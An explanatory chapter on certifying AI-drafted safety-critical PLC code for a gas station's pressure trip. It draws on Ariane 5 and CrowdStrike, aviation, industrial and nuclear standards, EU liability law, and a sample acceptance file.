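Europe's Ariane 5 rocket made its first flight on 4 June 1996. Its guidance depended on two identical computers that measured the rocket's motion and ran software reused from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers left this conversion unprotected because the number stayed well below the limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster.

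About 37 seconds after ignition, the number became too large and the conversion failed. The backup computer had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main flight computer processed as real measurements. The engine nozzles swung to one side, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and destroyed itself. The rocket and its four scientific satellites had cost roughly $370 million. The routine that failed was for aligning the instruments before launch and had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

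The inquiry found that the specification for these computers had not included Ariane 5's flight path. A fingerprint check before launch would have passed. The Regulator Task Force warns more generally that a new application may run parts of old software that never ran in earlier use, so a good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

A less dramatic version of the same accident could happen at the gas station. Its program converts current into pressure using a sensor range of 0 to 8 bar. If the company installs sensors that cover 0 to 10 bar and leaves the locked program unchanged, the program will still trip when the current passes 12 milliamps, but that current will now mean 5 bar instead of 4. Any review, test or proof that assumed the old sensors will no longer apply.

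### CrowdStrike: new data for the same program

CrowdStrike sells software that companies install on their computers to look for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike frequently updates it with data files that describe these signs. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world.

The file's format allowed for 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch went unnoticed for months because earlier files had never required the program to examine the 21st. The new file did, so the program tried to read a value beyond the end of its list. Because the program ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

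CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the failure also disrupted hospitals, banks and some emergency call centres. The defect was already in the program, so a fingerprint of the program would not have changed when the file arrived.

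A trip program also depends on data. If the limit of 4 bar is an adjustable setting stored outside the locked file, someone can type 40 instead of 4.0, and the valve will never close. The Regulator Task Force warns that wrong calibration data can keep a reactor's protection from tripping. When staff enter data by hand, it wants the system to show each value for confirmation, and an independent person to check a printout of all the values before the equipment goes back into service. It also requires a full test after any data change.

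The simplest protection for the gas station is to put the limit inside the locked file. If operators need to adjust the limit, the program should reject any value outside the range for which engineers proved the program correct.

### Security repairs

A plant that never changes its software can't fix the weaknesses people discover in it. Most of these are probably in the PLC's firmware, the built-in software from its maker, since the 300 lines do little besides read sensors and move a valve. If all 1,000 stations use the same PLC, the same attack may work at all of them.

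Such an attack also breaks the arithmetic behind the safety target. Multiplying the demand rate by the program's pfd assumes that the program is no more likely than usual to fail when the pressure rises. An intruder can open the regulating valve and disable the trip at the same moment. If this happened at a station once in 1,000 years, only the relief valve would be left, and the rate of burst pipes from attacks alone would be

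0.001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year,

twice the tolerable rate from all causes. Without the relief valve, it would be 100 times the tolerable rate.

Yet installing a firmware repair means redoing some of the checks. New firmware leaves the fingerprint of the 300 lines unchanged, but it changes the software that runs them. The table comparison and the proof still hold, because they concern the source code. The 919 tests ran on the old firmware, so the company has to repeat them and check that each scan still finishes in time.

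The company can reduce the conflict by making the PLC hard to reach. ONR says computer-based safety systems should have no digital connection to other networks, unless the operator shows that nobody could gain unauthorised access that way. If only somebody inside the locked station can exploit a weakness, the company can usually leave it in place until engineers have tested the repair. If intruders could exploit the weakness through a network, the company should disconnect the PLC at once and test the repair while the PLC is offline. Engineers would still have to connect a laptop to load new code, so isolation doesn't remove the risk entirely.

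Urgency is a poor reason to update every station at the same time. CrowdStrike's file was itself a security update, and the company could have limited the damage by sending it to a small group of computers first.

### Changing one line of the trip program

The regulator at Darlington avoided the problem of changes for a time by banning them. A gas company that has bought 10-bar sensors can't do that. The formula in the trip program has to become

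pressure = (current − 4) × 0.625.

A mistake in this line would corrupt all three pressure readings at once, even though the edit looks trivial. The Regulator Task Force allows no separate category of minor changes for safety systems, because any change could affect safety if made wrongly.

In the first step of the procedure, the people who did the hazard analysis consider what the plant's new sensors do when a wire breaks or the power fails, and whether they are accurate enough. If a sensor can be wrong by 1% of its range, increasing the range from 8 to 10 bar raises the possible error from 0.08 to 0.10 bar.

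The next step is the impact analysis, a written account of everything the change can affect. The Regulator Task Force expects it to list the affected software parts and data items, show how far the requirements are still met, and pay particular attention to the boundary between changed and unchanged code. At the gas station, the vote, the reset, the alarms and the operator's display all use the calculated pressure. The test simulator also needs changing because it imitates the old sensors. If nobody updates it, a correct program will fail its tests, and an engineer in a hurry might wrongly change the program to match the simulator.

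A programmer or an AI then edits the line. Another engineer uses a tool to show every difference between the old and new versions, and rejects the edit if anything outside the agreed scope has changed. If the build is reproducible, the engineer can compare the machine code in the same way. If only the conversion differs, the earlier evidence about the vote and the reset is still useful.

Reviewers have limited time, so they should use the impact analysis to choose what to reread. Computers can repeat every check, so the company rewrites any property that mentions current or sensor range, reruns all the proofs, and restarts the 919 simulated emergencies from zero with new random cases.

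Reviewers who did not work on the change examine the results and recommend approval or rejection. The company updates the safety documents and signs a new fingerprint, then installs the program at one station. There a technician feeds 10.5 milliamps into two sensor inputs. The new program should convert this to 4.06 bar and close the valve, whereas the old program would convert it to 3.25 bar and leave the valve open. If this test reveals a mistake, the correction goes through the whole procedure as a new change.

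### Editing the program or generating a new one

The company could instead give an AI the revised requirements and ask it to rewrite the whole program. This takes minutes, and a newer model may write better code than the original model did. But the result is a different program, even if only the sensor range requirement changed.

| Evidence | After editing one line | After generating a new program |
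|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Check the effects of the new sensors | The same, plus every choice the new draft makes |
| Human review | The line and the code that uses its result | All 300 lines |
| Proofs | Rerun all | Rerun all, perhaps with new intermediate statements |
| Simulated emergencies | Repeat all 919 | Repeat all 919 |
| Experience in service | Still counts for the unchanged parts | Starts again from nothing |
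| Approval | New | New |

The loss of experience can be large. If 1,000 stations have run the old program for five years, with one overpressure event per station every 10 years, the program has faced about 500 real emergencies. If it handled them all, we can be 99% confident that its pfd was no more than about 0.009. That doesn't meet the target of 0.005, but real emergencies include things that a simulator's builder may have forgotten. The Regulator Task Force accepts experience with another version of existing software only if an impact analysis shows that later releases haven't affected the parts in question. No such analysis is possible for a program that an AI has written from scratch.

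A new draft can also undo deliberate decisions. The old program might wait two seconds before shutting the valve because an engineer calculated that the pipes could stand it. The new one might wait five seconds, or leave out the rule that keeps the valve shut after a power cut. Reviewers who remember the old program may not expect these changes.

The company has to lock the generated code and should save the prompt as a record. A language model may write a different program from the same prompt, so teams can't keep the prompt as the master copy and regenerate the code for each new version, the way programmers rely on a good compiler to produce the same output from the same source.

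Generating a new program can still be the better choice, such as when the company moves to a different make of PLC or nobody understands the old code any more. The company should then budget for a complete review and keep the old program running until the new one has passed every check the old one passed.

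## Deciding whether to certify: what regulators and standards ask for

Suppose the gas company has a locked program, a clean review, 919 passed tests and a proof. Somebody still has to decide whether a town can depend on the program. Most of the rules for that decision are older than AI coding tools, and they differ on how far a certifier may rely on the finished program alone. The strongest support for that approach comes from aviation, while nuclear regulators reject it.

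### Tools that nobody has to trust

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, an industry document, as a way to show that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. Its rule about tools fits the common reassurance that human review is enough. A company that wants to use a tool's output without checking it in full must qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works. Code generators and compilers are a particular risk because they can put errors into the software (*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, 2025). But if engineers check the output as thoroughly as they would check a colleague's code, the company doesn't have to qualify the tool.

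An AI model would have trouble qualifying under DO-330, the companion document on tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that searches programs for errors, lists what the tool's developers would have to supply: a document setting out what the tool should do and where its coverage ends, a plan for verifying it, a procedure for handling anomalies, and controls to keep engineers on the qualified version. Nobody can write the first document in useful detail for a language model, because no specification settles which program the model should produce for a given request.

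Models also change often. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which borrows ideas from aviation for governing AI, explains that a company can reuse a qualified tool only if the version, the operating environment and the tool's requirements all stay the same. If the tool changes, the company has to analyse how much of the old qualification still holds, and it bears the burden of proof. An engineer who drafts code with an online model may not know when the supplier has updated it.

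The exemption for fully checked output lets a company use an AI that it has no grounds to trust. But full checking under DO-178C involves much more than reading the code. For the most critical software, the document sets 71 objectives. Verification accounts for 43 of them, and nearly half of those apply to the requirements and the design. The other 28 cover planning, development, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. The company has to meet them whether or not it qualifies the tool.

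Under DO-178C, engineers must also check code against detailed requirements, such as "treat a current below 3.6 milliamps as a failed sensor". If an AI turns a paragraph of prose straight into code and nobody has written those requirements, the engineers have nothing to check the code against.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Some people in aviation wanted a simpler test of the product itself. A group that included Michael Holloway of NASA reduced the existing rules to three "overarching properties" that any acceptable system should have.

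| Property | Meaning | How the AI's draft could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the system matches what people need | The requirements don't cover a broken wire |
| Correctness | The system behaves as described in all foreseeable conditions | The valve stays open when all three sensors jump above the limit together |
| Innocuity | Nothing added beyond the description does unacceptable harm | The AI has added a remote reset that nobody requested |

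None of the three refers to who wrote the code or how. A company that could demonstrate all three for the gas station's program would have good reason to call it safe, even if nobody knew where the code came from.

These properties are difficult to demonstrate. Tests and proofs can provide much of the evidence for correctness. Showing innocuity requires searching the code for anything superfluous, which is feasible in 300 lines. But intent depends on the pipes, the sensors and the town, so the evidence for it has to come from the people who studied them. The certifier will want to know whether those people did the hazard analysis before they saw the draft, which is a question about the process. The properties support judging the finished product only if "product" includes the requirements as well as the code.

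A company using the properties must also work out for itself which evidence will persuade the regulator. DO-178C remains the usual route to approval.

### Building the evidence afterwards

DO-178C also lets a company reverse-engineer missing requirements and design documents from existing code. A company that already has 300 good lines of code from an AI might hope to produce the rest of the paperwork this way. CAST-18, a 2003 position paper by aviation certification authorities, discusses the problems with doing this.

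Nuclear regulators also accept reverse engineering. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software wants existing software to undergo the same assessment of the final product as new software, but acknowledges that evidence about the original development will often be incomplete. If the specification is missing, engineers have to reconstruct it.

The other conditions on this concession rule out AI-written code that might otherwise seem to qualify. The software must have been developed to good engineering standards, and the case for it usually depends on a record of use in many other applications. The concession doesn't apply to software still under development, and the Task Force expects it to be the harder route in many cases. New AI-written code would have the disadvantages of old software but lack its main advantage, a record of use.

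Requirements derived from code can also repeat its errors. If somebody writes the gas station's requirements from the draft, the requirements will specify that the valve closes when exactly two sensors read high, and the code will match them perfectly. For this reason, the plan at Darlington was to write down the required behaviour without looking at the code. AI makes it more tempting to start from the code, since it can produce a complete and professional-looking requirements document from any program in minutes.

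### Where an AI fits among the tool classes of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 sorts development tools by the harm a mistake in them could do:

| Class | What a mistake in the tool can do | Typical example | Possible AI task at the gas station |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the program | Text editor | Tidying the minutes of a review |
| T2 | Let a defect go unnoticed | Test coverage tool | Writing tests or reviewing code |
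| T3 | Put a defect into the program | Compiler | Writing the 300 lines |

The same model can fall into different classes for different tasks. Code generation belongs in T3, though a company might argue that an AI assistant is T1, like a text editor, because an engineer reads everything it types. Unlike a text editor, the assistant generates code that sets details of the system's behavior, such as a two-second delay or the handling of negative pressures.

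For a T3 tool, the standard requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification. Without that evidence, the company must have effective measures to control the failures that the tool's mistakes could cause. An AI code generator can qualify only in this second way. As under aviation's similar rule, the company may use a tool it can't vouch for if it can deal with the mistakes. But the clause was written with compilers in mind. They translate a precisely defined language and make few mistakes, so the measures have much less to catch than they would with an AI code generator.

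In one of its tables, the standard advises against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 2 and above. This refers to a running system that uses AI to recover from its own faults, so it doesn't ban AI-written code.

### The nuclear regulators' common position

The Regulator Task Force takes the opposite view in its 2026 revision. It says it is widely accepted that safety assessment of software "cannot be limited to verification and testing of the end product". Its members want evidence about the product, the process people actually followed, and the competence of the staff.

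They also want the company and the regulator to agree at the start of the project on what evidence the company will produce and when. A company that waits until the program is finished to ask for an inspection has missed this step.

The chapter on tools has no section on language models, but its definition of a transformation tool covers anything that turns one stage of the work into the next, such as a code generator. Several of its requirements would be hard for an AI company's customer to meet:

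- The tool manufacturer's quality assurance documents must be available to the regulator.
- The company must analyse what kinds of fault the tool could introduce, and their consequences.
- The vendor must tell users about every anomaly it discovers.
- If the company changes to a different version, it must analyse the effect on the safety case.

The chapter also requires a special justification for using such a tool's output without review, including evidence that the tool accepts only valid input and preserves its meaning down to the final output. A request in English has no formal rules of validity, and the experiments with vague requests showed that a model can easily change the meaning. Someone therefore has to review all AI-generated code for a reactor's main safety systems. The Task Force doesn't consider that review sufficient, because it says checking a tool's output manually is difficult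 and introduces further uncertainty.

These rules are for the most critical nuclear systems, and regulators can relax some of them for less critical systems if the company justifies it. They don't bind a gas company, but the reasoning behind them applies there too.

The calculation on origin is enough to support the regulators' position, because it showed that a certifier who ignores where code came from loses useful information unless the checks are nearly perfect. This holds even though a consensus among regulators isn't proof, and a company can follow every procedure and still write bad code. No formula converts a well-kept plan into a probability of failure, and the Task Force concedes that nobody can quantify the quality of a piece of software.

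### Two legs

The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, applies this view by expecting the case for a computer-based safety system to have two parts. The first, production excellence, is evidence that the makers did every step well, from the first specification to commissioning. The second, independent confidence building, consists of outside checks of the finished system. Stronger evidence in one part may reduce how much the other needs, but both must be sound.

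When the independent examiners find many faults, ONR wants the company to correct them and also look for similar mistakes in its production process. The rule explains why: the faults are evidence against that process.

A long list of defects is a bad sign even when the company has corrected all of them. If the examiners catch 80% of defects and find eight, there were probably about ten, so about two remain after the company corrects the eight. If they find only one, the expected number remaining is about 0.25.

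Tracing the cause of the eight defects that the examination found can lead to the two it missed. If several came from one engineer misreading the sensor manual, or from one badly worded prompt, somebody can search for everything else that came from the same source. Someone who believes in judging the product alone might instead repeat the examination on the corrected program and accept it if the result is clean, but the same examination may well miss the same two defects again.

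An AI-drafted program doesn't automatically fail the production leg. The gas company can still show a good hazard analysis, a clear specification and testing by people who didn't write the specification. Coding is the weak step, because the company can show little about how the model produced the draft. ONR allows weak steps if the company adds activities that compensate for the specific weakness. A table of what the code does, like those the Darlington inspectors made, would be a good choice.

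The independent examiners can't repeat the company's compensating activity and count it again. Their version has to be suitably different. For instance, if the company uses one proof tool to make up for the AI's undocumented coding, the examiners need a second tool or a different method. ONR also expects an especially thorough demonstration of any unproven technique before examiners rely on it, and this applies to the new techniques that AI companies are bringing out.

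ONR reduces its demands for less critical systems. For a trip with a target as modest as 0.005, the tests and the proof can provide much of the case. Neither checks the requirements, so evidence about the process matters most there.

The 2023 guide that contains this rule still appears to be the latest, but the broader principles behind it are about to change. ONR announced a consultation on them in *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The consultation closed in September, and ONR said it expected to publish the final version in December. The consultation document lists programmable safety systems among the areas of change (ONR, 2026). Anyone preparing a nuclear safety case this winter should check the new wording first.

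### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin quickly said "no" to code from a language model, partly because of the documentation that IEC 61508 requires. He also wrote that, as far as he knows, the standards for aircraft, cars and industrial plants make no provision for such code.

The standards don't provide for AI authorship, but that doesn't necessarily rule out AI-generated code. Both DO-178C and IEC 61508 let a company use a tool it can't vouch for if it deals adequately with the tool's output.

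His point about documentation was stronger in July 2025 than it is now. FORGE, the system that has an AI write Java and sends it to three proof tools, also keeps files that link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and those lines to the mathematical models and the proofs. A certifier can use these links to trace any requirement through to its proof. AdaCore, which makes programming tools for safety-critical industries, now advertises a similar product. Its sales page, *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, promises to combine AI-written code with formal proof and full traceability to requirements.

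Yet in the FORGE paper, Wei and colleagues agree with much of what Ladkin says. They write that code accepted with minimal review "offers no path to certification", and they call their own results only a step towards it. People also had to write the structured requirements for all three test cases, which the paper describes as a considerable effort.

Some certification documents describe the program, such as a table linking requirements to code. A certifier can check each row against the program, whoever compiled the table. Others record events, such as two engineers approving the hazard analysis on 3 March, before any coding. Such a record is worthless if the event never took place, and a certifier can't discover that by examining the program. People can now use AI to write convincing documents of either kind with almost no effort. Certifiers should therefore rely less on how complete the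 paperwork looks, and should talk to the engineers and compare the dates on the files.

### What each industry has said about AI-written code

Regulators have written a lot about AI that runs inside aircraft and plants, but very little about ordinary code drafted by AI.

Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, is moving towards AI requirements for particular domains. At an event in Cologne, companies had demonstrated AI systems for the cockpit, safety work and certification. Neither EASA nor the FAA in the US seems to have issued a rule for AI-written airborne code, so DO-178C applies as it would to any other tool's output.

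No rail regulator appears to have published a position on AI-written signalling code. The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, uses the same three tool classes as IEC 61508, and a company could reason from those classes.

The nuclear industry has come closest to addressing AI-generated code. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, describes the use of generative AI to write and test software as "of particular concern", but gives it only a sentence before returning to AI that runs in the plant. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes that the industry agree principles for using AI in the safety lifecycle, for example to generate evidence for safety cases. It judges today's AI standards too immature to use for assessing running AI systems. The Regulator Task Force says that its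 positions still apply to AI but devotes no chapter to it.

Adelard also expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. A gas company that bans AI from its own trip program may therefore still buy AI-written code inside the PLC or a pressure sensor. ONR warns that a company can't justify a bought-in device without substantial information from its maker, and static analysis isn't possible without the code. The company should ask for both before it signs the purchase contract.

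For industrial plants, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report in 2024, TR 5469, that covers both AI that performs safety functions and AI used to develop them. It contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin, who has criticised the report in print, says a much more detailed successor, numbered 22440, is in preparation. The successor concerns neural networks used as parts of critical systems.

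A company can't safely treat this silence as permission, though it isn't a prohibition either. The sensible course is to tell the regulator or assessor about the AI before the project starts and agree on what evidence will be needed. The nuclear regulators already require such an agreement for every project.

### Who may sign

IEC 61508 requires a functional safety assessment, in which somebody independent judges whether the evidence supports the system's safety. The required independence rises with the SIL:

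| Level | Least independent assessor the standard accepts |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A person outside the work |
| SIL 2 | A person outside the work, or a separate department if the job is novel or complex |
| SIL 3 | A separate department, or a separate organisation if the job is novel or complex |
| SIL 4 | A separate organisation |

The gas station's trip is a conventional SIL 2 function, but a company that has never used AI for protection code should treat the job as novel and have another department assess it. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, also requires the assessment team to include at least one senior competent person who took no part in the design.

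Nuclear regulators have stricter requirements. The Task Force requires reviewers who are competent, belong to a different organisation from the supplier, and had no part in developing, buying or producing the system. They must examine the final version of the software and the process that produced it, including the people, tools and documents involved. Where practicable, they must use different tools from the developers'. The Task Force recognises that outsiders may know too little about the plant to assess it well. At the gas station, the company can reduce this risk by giving the assessor the hazard analysis and the prompts, and by arranging an afternoon with the engineer who knows the old pipes.

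For the most critical nuclear systems, ONR adds another layer. Someone independent of the examiners has to judge whether the examiners chose adequate methods.

An AI reviewer can't fill any of these roles. Under IEC 61508 it is a T2 tool that can miss a defect, and it can't hold a post in a separate department. Its report can go in the file as evidence, but a person has to weigh it.

The PLC's own certificate doesn't help much either. Testing bodies certify many safety PLCs as suitable for use up to SIL 3, but the certificate covers the hardware, the firmware and the maker's library blocks, not the 300 lines of code that the gas company loads.

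### Who is liable

An engineer who signs without doing the checks may be held personally responsible, but the signature doesn't relieve the company of its own duties. In Britain, for example, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public, so far as is reasonably practicable.

Adelard warns that companies often add a human to an AI system as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for problems they may have no way to detect. The warning is about operators who supervise AI in a plant, but it also applies to code reviewers if the company gives them two days and no hazard analysis and expects them to sign. A reviewer's signature is useful evidence only if the reviewer has enough time and information to judge the code and the authority to refuse.

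Three EU laws might seem to deal with AI-written code, and they reach it to very different degrees.

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when companies use them as safety components in the supply of gas, water, heating or electricity. But the Act counts a system as AI only if it infers its outputs from its inputs. A saved program that compares three pressures with a fixed limit doesn't do that, so on the most natural reading the Act doesn't apply to it. The assistant that wrote the program is an AI system, but the high-risk list doesn't include writing PLC code.

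The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements sold in the EU. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, take care over third-party components, and fix vulnerabilities, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The PLC maker and a contractor that sells complete trip systems will both have to comply. A program that a gas company writes for its own stations and never sells seems to fall outside the Act.

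Liability law has the broadest scope. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for death, injury and damage to private property caused by a defect, even if it was not negligent. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. If the trip fails in an EU country and a burst pipe injures a family, the family could therefore sue the gas company over the program itself.

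A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company does not. In most countries the company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would fail for the missing zero-milliamp check, since many textbooks explain what zero milliamps means.

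It is unclear whether the family or the gas company could recover anything from the AI's supplier. The directive treats AI systems as products but excludes "mere source code" because it is information, and a model's draft is source code. No court has yet decided whether a supplier shares liability for a program that a customer reviewed, compiled and installed, and suppliers usually disclaim responsibility in their contracts for what customers do with the output. The gas company should therefore plan to bear the loss itself.

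### An acceptance file for the gas station

All this evidence has to go into a file that somebody can use to make a decision. The file shouldn't be longer than necessary. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR says it wants safety cases to be practical documents that help people run a plant safely, and complains of documents produced mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. A file for the gas station's trip could consist of ten claims.

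| Claim | Evidence | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The target is right | Hazard study giving 0.1 demands a year, a relief valve pfd of 0.02 and a trip pfd of 0.005 | Nobody compared the pressure limit with the actual pipes |
| The requirements are complete | Analysis of every sensor reading high, low, frozen or dead, finished before anyone saw the draft | Somebody derived the requirements from the code |
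| The company knows what the AI contributed | Model and version, prompts, and a list of the AI's assumptions with an engineer's decision on each | An assumption has no decision beside it |
| The code meets the requirements | Tables of required and actual behaviour, and proofs of the agreed properties | An unexplained difference, or a proof that assumes every sensor works |
| The reviewers can find defects | Their results on planted defects, including missing checks | They missed most of the planted omissions |
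| The trip is reliable enough | 919 clean tests on the real PLC, or about 9,200 if the code may use only a tenth of the target | The simulator never has a dead sensor, or the company tried many drafts and kept the one that passed |
| The process was sound | Dated plans and records, and a count of defects found at each stage | Late checks found many defects and the company only corrected them |
| The assessor is independent | Names, employers and roles | The assessor wrote, bought or supplied part of the system |
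| The station runs the approved program | Signed fingerprint, build record, and a site test in which the valve closes | The fingerprints differ |
| The approval has limits | A list of changes that end it, such as new sensors, new firmware or more frequent demands | Nobody has the job of watching for them |

The company should write down the grounds for refusing certification before the results come in. Otherwise, an assessor under pressure to reopen a station is likely to find a reason to accept weak evidence.

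This process would reveal two defects in the AI's original draft. The independent team would feed zero milliamps into two sensor inputs, raise the simulated pressure and see the valve stay open. A table comparing required and actual behaviour would then show that the valve also stays open when all three readings jump above 4 bar at once. The company could repair both defects in an afternoon, and the corrected program might be safe.

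The assessor should still refuse it at this point. The comparison `votes = 2` is a coding mistake, so someone has to review every other place where the program tests for an exact number, such as the count that triggers the alarm. The missing check is a gap in the requirements, so the hazard team has to go back through all the inputs. It might ask what happens if a sensor freezes at its last reading, if the reset button jams, or if a fitter leaves the sensors' shared valve closed. If the team finds that nobody has specified how long a maintenance bypass may stay on, then overlooking the broken wire was not an isolated mistake, and the company has to redo the requirements before anyone changes the code.

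When the program comes back, the independent team repeats the comparison and the proofs, and starts the 919 tests over with new random cases. If the team finds nothing serious and the search for related mistakes has found none, the assessor can accept the program with conditions. The approval would cover one version of the code, running on one make of PLC with one firmware version, with sensors that read from 0 to 8 bar and a working relief valve beside it.
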